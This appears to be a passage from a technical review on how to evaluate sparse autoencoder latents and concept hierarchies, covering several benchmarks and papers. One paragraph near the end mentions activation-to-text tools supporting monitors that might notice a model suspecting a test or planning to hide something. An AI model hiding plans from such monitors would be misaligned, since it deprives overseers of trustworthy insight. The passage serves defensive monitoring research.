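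- Explanations should be as exact as possible, with no abstraction. They answer that it isn't clear which level of detail would be the right one.

The objection about existing words seems strongest against Hewitt and colleagues' own example. Their new word lets people refer to Gemma's preferences, but it doesn't describe them. To find out what the preferences were, Hewitt and colleagues read the answers and described them in ordinary English as effusive or as refusals. The contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring answers may also mix several concepts, and a single word would hide that. Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words don't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They count a word as successful if it lets people communicate something useful.

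### Telling the explanations apart

A new name, like an old one, needs testing. Three tests together can separate most of the explanations:

| Explanation | Does a short description predict new cases? | Does changing the activations have the expected effect? | Can people learn the group from examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method failed | No | No | No |
| The list is incomplete or covers another aspect | Yes | Yes | Yes, quickly |
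| The model groups things as people don't | No | Yes | Slowly, or not at all |

A group's description can predict new cases even if the model didn't learn the group, because the group may already exist in the data. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated their analysis, no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds still matched individual types of amino acid. A description such as "fires on glycine" would predict new cases for those latents.

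Intervention can also separate latents that look alike. Simon and Zou compared latents that fire on glycine in general with latents that fire on glycine when it recurs at every third position, as it does in collagen. Raising the general latents at a single glycine changed the model's prediction only at that position, but raising the periodic ones also made glycine more likely at a hidden position three places along. In chess, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, reports that amplifying concept directions inside the network improved its puzzle solving.

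People may fail to learn a group because it is meaningless, because it is too hard, or because they saw too few examples. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study had only about four puzzles per concept to learn from. Teaching the same group to another network can help show whether it is meaningless. If the network learns it and people don't, the group probably carries real information that people can't yet use. The student network in that study was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so a network with a different design would be a stronger test.

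These tests don't show whether the human list is missing a category or sorts things by a different property, but an evaluator can usually tell by looking at the group's members. A missing category fits into the existing tree, as a new species of sparrow would fit under "sparrow". The flying-animals latent includes some birds, mammals and insects but not penguins, so it cuts across the existing branches. An evaluator would need a second list that sorts animals by how they move.

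## Can groupings be judged without a list of categories?

An evaluator may suspect that a latent groups animals by how they move but have no list that sorts them that way. Without such a list, the evaluator can check whether a hierarchy has the right form, whether a judge can tell a group's members from outsiders, or whether similarities in a model's representations resemble the similarities people see. All three tests still depend on somebody's judgement, but at different points.

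### Checking the form of a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues drew up seven requirements from earlier research on taxonomies and sparse autoencoders. The requirements apply to any hierarchy whose parents are more general than their children, not only is-a hierarchies. For example, "tennis racket" can go under "tennis", although a racket isn't a kind of tennis.

| Requirement | What it means for "tennis" |
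|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can recognise what each latent stands for |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" |
| Sibling similarity | The latents under "tennis" resemble one another |
| Activation implication | "Tennis" fires whenever "tennis racket" does |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" usually fires at least as strongly as "tennis racket" |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" fires, some latent under it often fires too |
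| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" fires more strongly when the latents under it do |

For interpretability they use the MonoSemanticity score, the measure of image similarity that Klotz and colleagues also tested:

$$s_m(f)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)\,\cos\big(e(x_i),e(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j}\tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)}$$

Here $\tilde a_f(x)$ is the activation of latent $f$ on image $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $e(x)$ is the image's embedding, the list of numbers an image encoder produces for it. A low score means the latent fires on varied images, which the team takes as a sign of a general concept. A link therefore passes the abstractness test if the parent's score is lower than the child's. For sibling similarity, the team takes the 20 images that activate each child most strongly, averages their embeddings weighted by activation, and computes the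 mean cosine similarity between the children's averages.

The other four scores use only the activations of a parent, $a_p$, and its children, $a_c$:

$$\text{implication}=P(a_p>0 \mid a_c>0),\qquad \text{dominance}=P(a_p\ge a_c \mid a_p>0,\ a_c>0)$$

$$\text{refinement}=P(\text{some } a_c>0 \mid a_p>0),\qquad \text{correlation}=\rho\big(a_p,\ \max_c a_c\big)$$

The symbol $\rho$ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, computed over the images on which at least one child fires. Suppose "tennis" has a single child, "tennis racket", and both fire on four images:

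| Image | "Tennis" | "Tennis racket" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |

Implication is a perfect 1.0, but dominance is only 0.5 and the correlation is −1, because "tennis" weakens as "tennis racket" grows stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. In ordinary feature absorption, the parent stops firing, which a yes-or-no score can detect. In soft absorption, the parent still fires, so F1 and the ancestor scores would miss the problem.

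### Mostly two levels

The team trained six types of autoencoder on model activations for captioned photographs from the web. The activations came from two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and from layer 26 of 35 in Gemma-4 E2B, a Google language model that also accepts images. Each autoencoder had about 6,100 latents. The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three seeds.

| Autoencoder | How it works | Latents in the hierarchy | Of these, at the third level or deeper |
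|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of latents active | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Penalises activity differently in separate groups of latents | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | Must reconstruct well with small dictionaries and large ones | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | Must reconstruct well with few active latents and with many | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | Picks latents one at a time to explain what remains | 0 | 0 |
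| H-SAE | Attaches a small autoencoder to each upper latent | 6,137 | 0 |

Only H-SAE comes with a hierarchy. For the others, Grandien and colleagues linked two latents if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by how strongly the child fired. They then removed very small trees, parents with a huge number of children, and links that skipped a level. High implication scores therefore partly result from how the links were chosen. When the team instead linked latents by the cosine similarity of their activations, implication was much lower, but the main trends stayed the same.

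Matching pursuit left 6% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings unexplained, compared with 11% to 14% for the other designs. But it produced no hierarchy, probably because its step-by-step procedure makes similar latents less likely to fire together.

The plain TopK autoencoder scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity, though its training does not encourage a hierarchy. But its parents and children fired with inconsistent strengths, and its children seldom fired when their parents did. The Matryoshka design with nested sparsity had the only deep hierarchy and better activation scores. However, about 1,700 of its latents nearly duplicate a sibling, firing together with it on more than half of the images on which either fires. Such near-duplicates raise the sibling similarity score.

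Muchane and colleagues designed H-SAE for language models. Its structure ensures high implication and refinement scores, but its abstractness score was close to zero because the children's images were nearly always more varied than the parent's. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most activated one of its children had nothing recognisable in common. The design may work better on language than this result suggests, because Muchane and colleagues trained it on far more data, all of it text, whereas Grandien and colleagues used fewer than three million photographs.

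Every design that produced a hierarchy showed soft absorption, with many parents weakening as their children grew stronger, even though the average correlation was above zero. The sizes of the hierarchies barely changed between seeds, but this doesn't show that the same latents appeared each time, a harder test that standard autoencoders often fail.

### The two meanings of "pool"

One parent latent in the deep hierarchy fired on swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and the team attributes this grouping to the word "pool". In the same hierarchy, angels appeared among the birds, probably because both have wings and feathers.

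The pool latent can have the right form by having more specific children and firing whenever they do. An evaluator who wants an is-a hierarchy would reject it, since no ordinary category covers both a pond and a billiards table. But someone who wants to know how CLIP organises images has learned something true. Similarly, a tree that puts penguin under "sea animal" and one that puts it under "bird" can both meet all seven requirements.

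The similarity scores don't help with this, because they appear to use the embeddings of the same encoder whose latents they evaluate. If CLIP places billiards tables near swimming pools, the sibling score counts the two as similar. The encoder now determines what counts as similar, instead of WordNet's editors, and CLIP learned much of that from human captions. The MonoSemanticity score is also a questionable basis for abstractness, because it did poorly at distinguishing trained autoencoders from untrained ones in Klotz and colleagues' tests.

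To check their measures, Grandien and colleagues applied them to ImageNet's class tree, treating each class as a latent that fires on its own images. In 94% of parent-child links, the parent's images were more varied than the child's, as the abstractness test assumes. This check still relies on a reference taxonomy, because ImageNet's tree comes from WordNet. It is also a weaker test than it seems, because even a random group of classes would have more varied images than a typical member class, so a nonsense tree would probably pass. Sibling similarity should detect such a tree, but the team reports no score for a shuffled one. The check doesn't cover the four activation scores.

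Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't fully capture whether a hierarchy is meaningful to people, and they recommend human inspection too. They add that the importance of each score depends on the purpose. Someone exploring a model's concepts mostly needs sensible links, while someone trying to change the model's behaviour by adjusting a parent and its children needs consistent activations.

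### Links that predict but don't classify

A latent that fires only where a broader one does may still not be a kind of the broader one. To study this, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed latents through the training of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found 51 that appeared early and persisted. They then linked latents by containment, where the broader latent fires on most of the words that activate the narrower one.

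A link between two latents counted as taxonomic if they shared at least four of their eight most activating words or word pieces, and as predictive otherwise. In a predictive link, one latent's firing makes the other's likely, but the two don't represent a category and its subcategory. Of the 916 links in the hierarchy around the 51 latents, 99.6% were predictive, as were 95.2% of the 3,409 other links.

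The criterion is strict enough to miss real is-a links. An "animal" latent might respond most to "dog", "cat" and "horse", and a "bird" latent to "sparrow", "robin" and "finch". The two lists share no words, so the criterion would classify the link as predictive, even though every bird is an animal. The 99.6% figure is therefore probably too high.

A hierarchy that the team examined more closely points the same way, though. Its top latent fired on words that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "However". The team judged only three of the 15 latents directly beneath it to be real specialisations. Others responded to text around slashes or hashtags, and were included because they tend to fire in the same passages as the top latent. Grandien and colleagues also linked latents based on co-firing, but they used a different rule and worked with images, so the Pythia figures don't transfer directly.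 They did find a few parents whose children were related only by co-occurrence.

### Finding the intruder

An evaluator can also ask whether a judge sees what a latent's examples have in common. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, whether or not anyone can put the difference into words. They adapted a test that researchers had used on groups of words, and each round has three steps:

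1. Draw four short passages that activate the latent at a similar strength, and highlight the words on which it fires.
2. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other latents but not this one, with random words highlighted.
3. Ask the judge to pick the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

The intruder test guards against the tendency to find a reason for any group, which weakened Dalvi and colleagues' annotations. Answers to the test can be wrong, so a latent that fires on an arbitrary mixture should score near 20%.

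Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges themselves, on 105 latents from autoencoders trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% when the passages were drawn from those that activated the latent most strongly. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the latents, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven.

Scores from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 language model, had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, although the human judges found most latents more interpretable than Claude's scores implied. Two people judged the same 40 latents, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. But each person saw only three to five rounds per latent, and Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other, so the agreement is hard to estimate precisely. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached only 0.52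 against the human scores, so the result depends on the judge's ability as well as on the latent.

The source of the intruder determines how fine a distinction the judge must make. If four passages mention sparrows and the intruder is about steel, the judge can spot it without knowing whether the latent stands for sparrows, birds or animals. To test a boundary, an evaluator could instead draw intruders from a neighbouring latent. The test also doesn't measure what a latent misses, so a high score is like high precision with unknown recall.

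Paulo and Belrose tried a variant in which all five passages activate the latent, but one activates it at a different strength. If latents just switched on for members of a category and off for everything else, the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, could only guess. It picked the odd one out 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth. With four weak passages and one strong one, it did worse than chance, at about 13%. This asymmetry is hard to explain, but the 51% result suggests that many latents mean something slightly different at low strength.

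### Scoring descriptions

In the more common method, which Simon and Zou applied to proteins, a judge predicts a latent's activity from a written description. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each word. Detection and fuzzing are simpler, and the table compares them with two methods that need no description.

| Method | What the judge does | Correlation with human intruder scores |
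|---|---|---|
| Intruder test | A language model picks the outsider among five passages | 0.75 |
| Example embedding | A small model measures which passages are similar | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | A language model reads a description and decides whether the highlighted words activate the latent | 0.77 |
| Detection | A language model reads a description and decides whether anything in a passage activates the latent | 0.48 |

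A low score for a description can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the description is poor. The intruder test uses no description, which rules out the second possibility and avoids choices about how many examples to show the description's writer and how long the description should be. But the test doesn't name the latent, and knowing that two latents are coherent doesn't show whether one is a kind of the other. Fuzzing, which uses descriptions, agrees with people's intruder scores about as well as the methods without descriptions do, so descriptions need not distort the results much.

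Example embedding is much cheaper than the other methods because it needs no large language model. It takes the average similarity of a new passage $q$ to passages that activate the latent, $E^+$, and subtracts its average similarity to passages that don't, $E^-$:

$$\Delta(q)=\frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q,e)-\frac{1}{|E^-|}\sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q,e)$$

The latent scores well if passages that activate it have a higher $\Delta$ than passages that don't. With an off-the-shelf embedding model, the scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human scores. Paulo and Belrose raised this to 0.78 by retraining the embedding model on about 300 latents from another model, all of which had already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The embedding model thus learned what counts as similar from latents that a language model could already describe, so the method may undervalue latents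 that have a pattern but are hard to describe.

### Translating activations into free text

Another recent approach drops the fixed set of latents as well as the category list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a paragraph of text. The other, which sees only that paragraph, learns to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small gap between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat h$, and the team reports the share of variation that survives:

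$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The text can use any word, so nobody has to decide in advance whether "bird" or "flying animal" is available.

Some evidence shows that the text is connected to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 used "rabbit" as the last word of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit and related words in that text to fit a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

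The method often gets details wrong. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the text it produces may mention a king whom the passage never names. The researchers found the general themes more reliable than the specifics, and trusted a claim more if it recurred at neighbouring words. An evaluator can therefore rely on the text less as the categories get finer.

A text can get a good reconstruction score even if its words don't mean what readers take them to mean. The text stays readable mainly because, before the main training, both copies practised on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the finished system keeps the style of those summaries. Its categories are therefore those of ordinary English as another Claude model uses it. If that model usually calls penguins birds rather than sea animals, the explanations may do so too, whatever the activation represents. Each text describes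 one activation, so an evaluator who wants groups still has to sort the texts.

Anthropic's interpretability team is moving towards such tools anyway, for practical reasons. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, the team has turned from fully explaining networks towards safety work that can be useful in the near term. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs catches less. Translating activations into text works well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A loose description may be enough for a monitor to notice that a model suspects a test or plans to hide something.

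### Which is the odd one out?

Psychologists can study how people group things without giving them categories. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed people pictures of three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. The objects came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects that people can name and picture, and the analysis published in 2020 covered 1.46 million answers. Goodman said that any claim of similarity needs a respect in which the things are similar, and here the third object supplies it. With a wheelbarrow as the third object, nearly everyone would pair a bat with a mouse. With a sparrow, some people would pair the bat with the mouse because both are mammals, and others would pair it with the sparrow because both fly.

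There are over a billion possible sets of three, so the team fitted a model to fill in the rest. Each object $i$ gets a list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}_i$, none of them negative, and the chance that people pair $i$ with $j$ and reject $k$ is

$$P(i,j \mid k)=\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}+e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}+e^{\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}}$$

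Training adjusts the numbers to make the observed answers likely, and a penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero. Suppose there are two dimensions, "mammal" and "flies". The bat has 1 on both, the mouse has 1 only on "mammal", and the sparrow has 1 only on "flies". The formula then gives a 42% chance that people pair the bat with the mouse, a 42% chance that they pair it with the sparrow, and a 16% chance that they pair the mouse with the sparrow. The real data produced 49 dimensions. People named them afterwards based on the objects that scored highest on each, using labels such as "animal-related" and "food-related".

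In the bat example, no prediction could be right more than 42% of the time, because people disagree. To measure this limit, called the noise ceiling, the researchers gave 1,000 of the sets to about 25 people each and averaged the share who chose the most common answer. The average was about 67%. The 49 dimensions predicted individual answers 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so there was little room for improvement. But the noise ceiling, like kappa, doesn't distinguish random disagreement from disagreement between two groups that each answer consistently.

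A larger set of 4.7 million human judgements followed in 2023 and gave 66 dimensions. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues collected as many answers from a language model and from a model that also accepts pictures. These answers also gave 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, with clusters of objects similar to those in the human data. The same year, Florian Mahner and colleagues tested an image classifier. They treated the two images with the most similar activations as the pair, then derived dimensions as Hebart's team had. The classifier's dimensions leaned towards visual properties, while people's leaned towards meaning.

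The two studies are compatible. Du and colleagues recorded the answers of models that had learned from a great deal of human writing about animals and food. Mahner and colleagues looked inside a network that had learned only to label photographs. An evaluator who wants to know how a model groups things internally needs to look inside it too, and must then choose a layer and a measure of similarity.

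Odd-one-out data replace the category list with a list of objects and a group of participants, and both affect the result. An evaluator can't use these objects to test how a model treats abstract ideas or parts of speech. Birdwatchers might also pair sparrows differently from the online workers who supplied most of the answers. The dimensions don't form a hierarchy either. An object can score highly on both an animal dimension and a bird dimension, but the formula doesn't place one under the other. To recover that link, an evaluator would have to check whether every object that scores highly for "bird" also scores highly for "animal", which is the activation implication test again.

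## Can researchers build test cases whose right answer is known?

Researchers don't need a category list or a judge if they build the right answer into the test. They choose some concepts, generate data from them, run the method on the data, and check whether it finds those concepts. The simplest tests of this kind don't use a neural network. An autoencoder takes only lists of activations as input, so researchers can make up the lists themselves.

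### Artificial activations with a built-in hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created 16,384 artificial concepts, which they call features. Each feature is a random direction in a space of 768 activations, and an artificial activation list is a sum of the features that fire:

$$\mathbf{a}=\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero for most features), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. The features have no names, but the procedure is easier to follow if we call one of them "animal" and one of its children "bird". The program makes each list in four steps:

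1. It draws which features fire. The chance ranges from 40% for the most common features to 0.05% for the rarest.
2. It switches off every feature whose parent isn't firing, so "bird" never fires without "animal".
3. If several children of one parent are firing, it keeps one at random, so nothing is both a bird and a fish.
4. It gives the remaining features their strengths, makes each child stronger when its parent is stronger, and adds everything up.

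Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top and three levels below it, with four children per parent (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features). The other 5,504 features have no parents or children. Steps 2 and 3 switch features off, so the team raises the starting chances to compensate. If "animal" should fire 10% of the time and "bird" 2%, "bird" starts with a 20% chance, plus a correction for its siblings.

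In this design, the activations for a bird always contain the "animal" direction plus a second, nearly perpendicular direction. Park and colleagues reported much the same arrangement in real language models.

The team recommends training autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because a real language model probably also has more concepts than an autoencoder has latents. One recovery score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different feature so that the directions agree as well as possible overall, then averages the agreement:

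$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)}|\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i|$$

where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. The other score is F1. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature with the closest direction and checks whether the two fire on the same inputs.

Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both scores, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features badly. The team varied the number of activations while keeping all 16,384 features, so that the feature directions overlapped more in the smaller spaces. With more overlap, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well. It was evidently using accidental overlaps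 to rebuild the activations from the wrong features. Researchers could not have shown this on a language model, because its true features are unknown.

Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations did contain the information. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because the team tuned a threshold for each of them but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

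Neither recovery score directly measures whether the trees are correct. If the "animal" latent fails to fire on birds, its F1 drops, but one low score barely changes an average over 4,096 latents. Since the true hierarchy is available, an evaluator could also compute ancestor precision and recall for the autoencoder's links, which the paper doesn't do.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong concepts

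Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler artificial case with no hierarchy, in which 3,200 independent features share a 100-dimensional activation space and about 20 features fire at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the right answer. They tested TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, along with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent.

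When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. Those three designs still explained about 67% of the variation in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonably good.

The team then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. All four designs explained 71% of the variation, so reconstruction scores alone could not distinguish them. But TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

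The two papers disagree about Matryoshka autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. The average similarity between its learned features and the true ones was 0.31 with 20 active latents and 0.38 with 100. TopK came first, with 0.64 and 0.83. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first, though they didn't test plain TopK. The teams used different recovery formulas and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had added a training term that revives inactive Matryoshka latents. Researchers can use a known answer to measure how well a particular autoencoder did, but the ranking of designs still depends on how the autoencoders are trained.

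### Random parts that score almost as well

Nobody knows the right answer for a real language model, but researchers can build an autoencoder that should do badly. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their autoencoders at random values and trained the rest as usual. They made three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that latents add to the reconstruction stay random.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** these directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
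- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when latents fire stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder can learn.

If the standard tests measure learned concepts, fully trained autoencoders should easily beat these versions. One of these tests, causal editing, swaps latents to see whether the model can be made to place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

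| Version | Variation explained | Accuracy of a probe on one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The team measured interpretability with detection, in which a language model uses a latent's description to predict which passages activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90, and the best random version scored 0.87.

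The paper's summary that the random versions "match" the trained ones is too strong. The summary uses the best random version for each test, taking the probing figure from the frozen decoder and the causal editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder. Across two autoencoder designs and three model layers, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, and it was better in all 30 on reconstruction. The frozen decoder's random directions also carried some information, because the team drew them to follow the overall spread of the real activations.

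The gaps are still small, and an interpretability score of 0.90 is unimpressive if latents that could barely move from their random starting directions score 0.87. Frozen versions are also a stricter comparison than the untrained autoencoders Klotz and colleagues used, because the parts that aren't frozen are still trained.

### Testing the tests

A known answer can also show which of the usual scores deserve trust. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for autoencoders. Most of its tests rely on human categories, such as professions, languages or news topics. Chanin rebuilt three of them with SynthSAEBench's features in place of the human categories:

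- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on a few latents to recognise a concept.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related concepts, such as professions. It then removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks that the others are less affected.
- **Spurious correlation removal** (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two concepts always go together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

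Human concepts may not correspond to single features. "The letter L", for example, might be split into one feature for the capital and another for the lower case. Some of the artificial concepts for probing and SCR were therefore combinations of features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and compared their test scores with their MCC. The table gives the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranks the autoencoders in exactly the same order as the known answer.

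| Test | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the type of concept |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing followed the known answer reasonably well, but TPP did not at its usual setting of ten latents. SCR looks acceptable at ten, but Chanin built a perfect autoencoder, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR. One possible reason is that a perfect autoencoder needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so removing ten also removes latents that the classifier could use.

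Sparse probing is also limited because it can separate poor autoencoders from decent ones but leaves little room to distinguish among the decent ones. With 16 latents and single-feature concepts, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on sparse probing, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also checked how much the scores change when the same autoencoder takes the same test with a different random seed. SAEBench's original version of sparse probing uses five datasets, and a newer version uses 113. With a single latent, an evaluator needs a gap of 0.035 on the original version, but only 0.004 on the newer one, to be confident after one run each that one autoencoder is better than another. With five latents, the gaps are 0.012 and 0.008. The newer version also separated very different autoencoders more clearly. Some of the improvement may come from its more careful way of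 training classifiers rather than from the extra datasets. The improvement is only in precision. The artificial test used Chanin's own concepts, so it can't show whether the 113 datasets contain better categories than the five.

Even the newer version was poor at distinguishing four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting. On several other tests, which of the four scored best depended on the random seed used in training.

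Two of the SAEBench tests, one for descriptions and one for causal editing, need real words, so Chanin couldn't rebuild them with nameless features. When Chanin took a real autoencoder and shuffled the directions that its latents add to the reconstruction, the scores for sparse probing and descriptions hardly changed, because these tests depend only on when a latent fires. F1 and IoU also measure only when a latent fires, so a latent can match "bird" perfectly and still do something unrelated to birds when a researcher increases its activation.

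### Real models with known inputs

Artificial activations can't show whether a language model has any of the built-in concepts. A compromise is to use a real model and control its input. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They generated about 382,000 training sentences and could set how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

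They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and first checked that the models represent the concepts. A linear classifier for each value, such as "past tense", recognised that value and did no better than chance on the others. Classifiers trained on the labels also found the concepts better than autoencoders did, until the correlation between two properties reached 0.9. Most latents responded to one concept, but the team generally needed about ten latents to capture a concept fully, which is an example of feature splitting measured against undisputed labels.

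The team then turned up the latent most associated with each value and measured the effect on all the others. The selectivity score is the effect on the intended value divided by the summed effects on values of unrelated properties. The average score was typically about 0.3. Since the sum covers seven to nine unrelated values, each moved on average between a third and a half as much as the intended one. The intervention was strong, at five times the latent's highest activation in the training data, and a weaker one might have fewer side effects. When the team turned up two latents together, their effects added up without interfering, though each latent still affected several concepts.

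Researchers can also know what is in the input when it comes from a game. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used small language models trained on lists of chess or Othello moves. The models never saw a board, but earlier studies had shown that linear classifiers can recover the positions of the pieces from the models' activations. The rules of chess define 768 properties of the form "there is a knight on F3", one for each of twelve kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

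The team proposed two scores. Coverage is the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property, averaged over the properties. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find the latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property, then measures how well those latents alone can rebuild the positions in 1,000 other games. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces would have a poor F1 for each piece, because it fires on only some of the positions that include that piece, but it could still help to rebuild the board.

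The state of a chess board is known exactly, but researchers still choose which of its properties to list. One latent responded whenever a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. None of the 768 properties on the team's list matched it, so they wrote a second list of strategic properties from their own knowledge of chess and earlier research on AlphaZero. They acknowledge that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions".

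An evaluator can compare an autoencoder's performance on one task with the best that supervision can achieve, rather than start from a list. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this for a well-studied task in GPT-2 Small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Given "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Ann". The researchers computed a supervised dictionary from the relevant concepts, such as the two names and their order. They then compared the autoencoders with this dictionary on how well each separated the concepts and how well it could be used to control the model.

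An autoencoder can pass this comparison with different concepts from the researchers' if its latents are just as useful, so a model isn't penalised for grouping things in its own way. The 2024 version of the paper found autoencoders less successful than supervised features at controlling the model, but the 2025 version reports that newer designs, including TopK, are competitive. The method is narrow. Someone has to understand a task well before they can build a dictionary for it, and a good result on choosing between two names is little evidence about concepts like "bird" or "animal".

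### Does the result carry over to real models?

One objection to these test cases is that the builder has already decided what form the right answer takes. In SynthSAEBench, every feature has at most one parent, and siblings never fire together. A "bagel" feature could go under "bread" or "breakfast food", but not both. An autoencoder that recovers such features has been tested only on trees, while a real model's concepts may form a lattice, in which a concept can have several parents. The benchmark also represents each concept as a single direction. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that some models might instead use a whole plane with no preferred directions, a case the benchmark does not include.

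Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept most of this. They had to guess how many features a real model has and how strongly those features overlap and correlate. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", meaning properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model. They reply that the benchmark sets a minimum standard. Researchers designed sparse autoencoders for concepts that are directions, so a design that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that correlations between features would only make their test harder.

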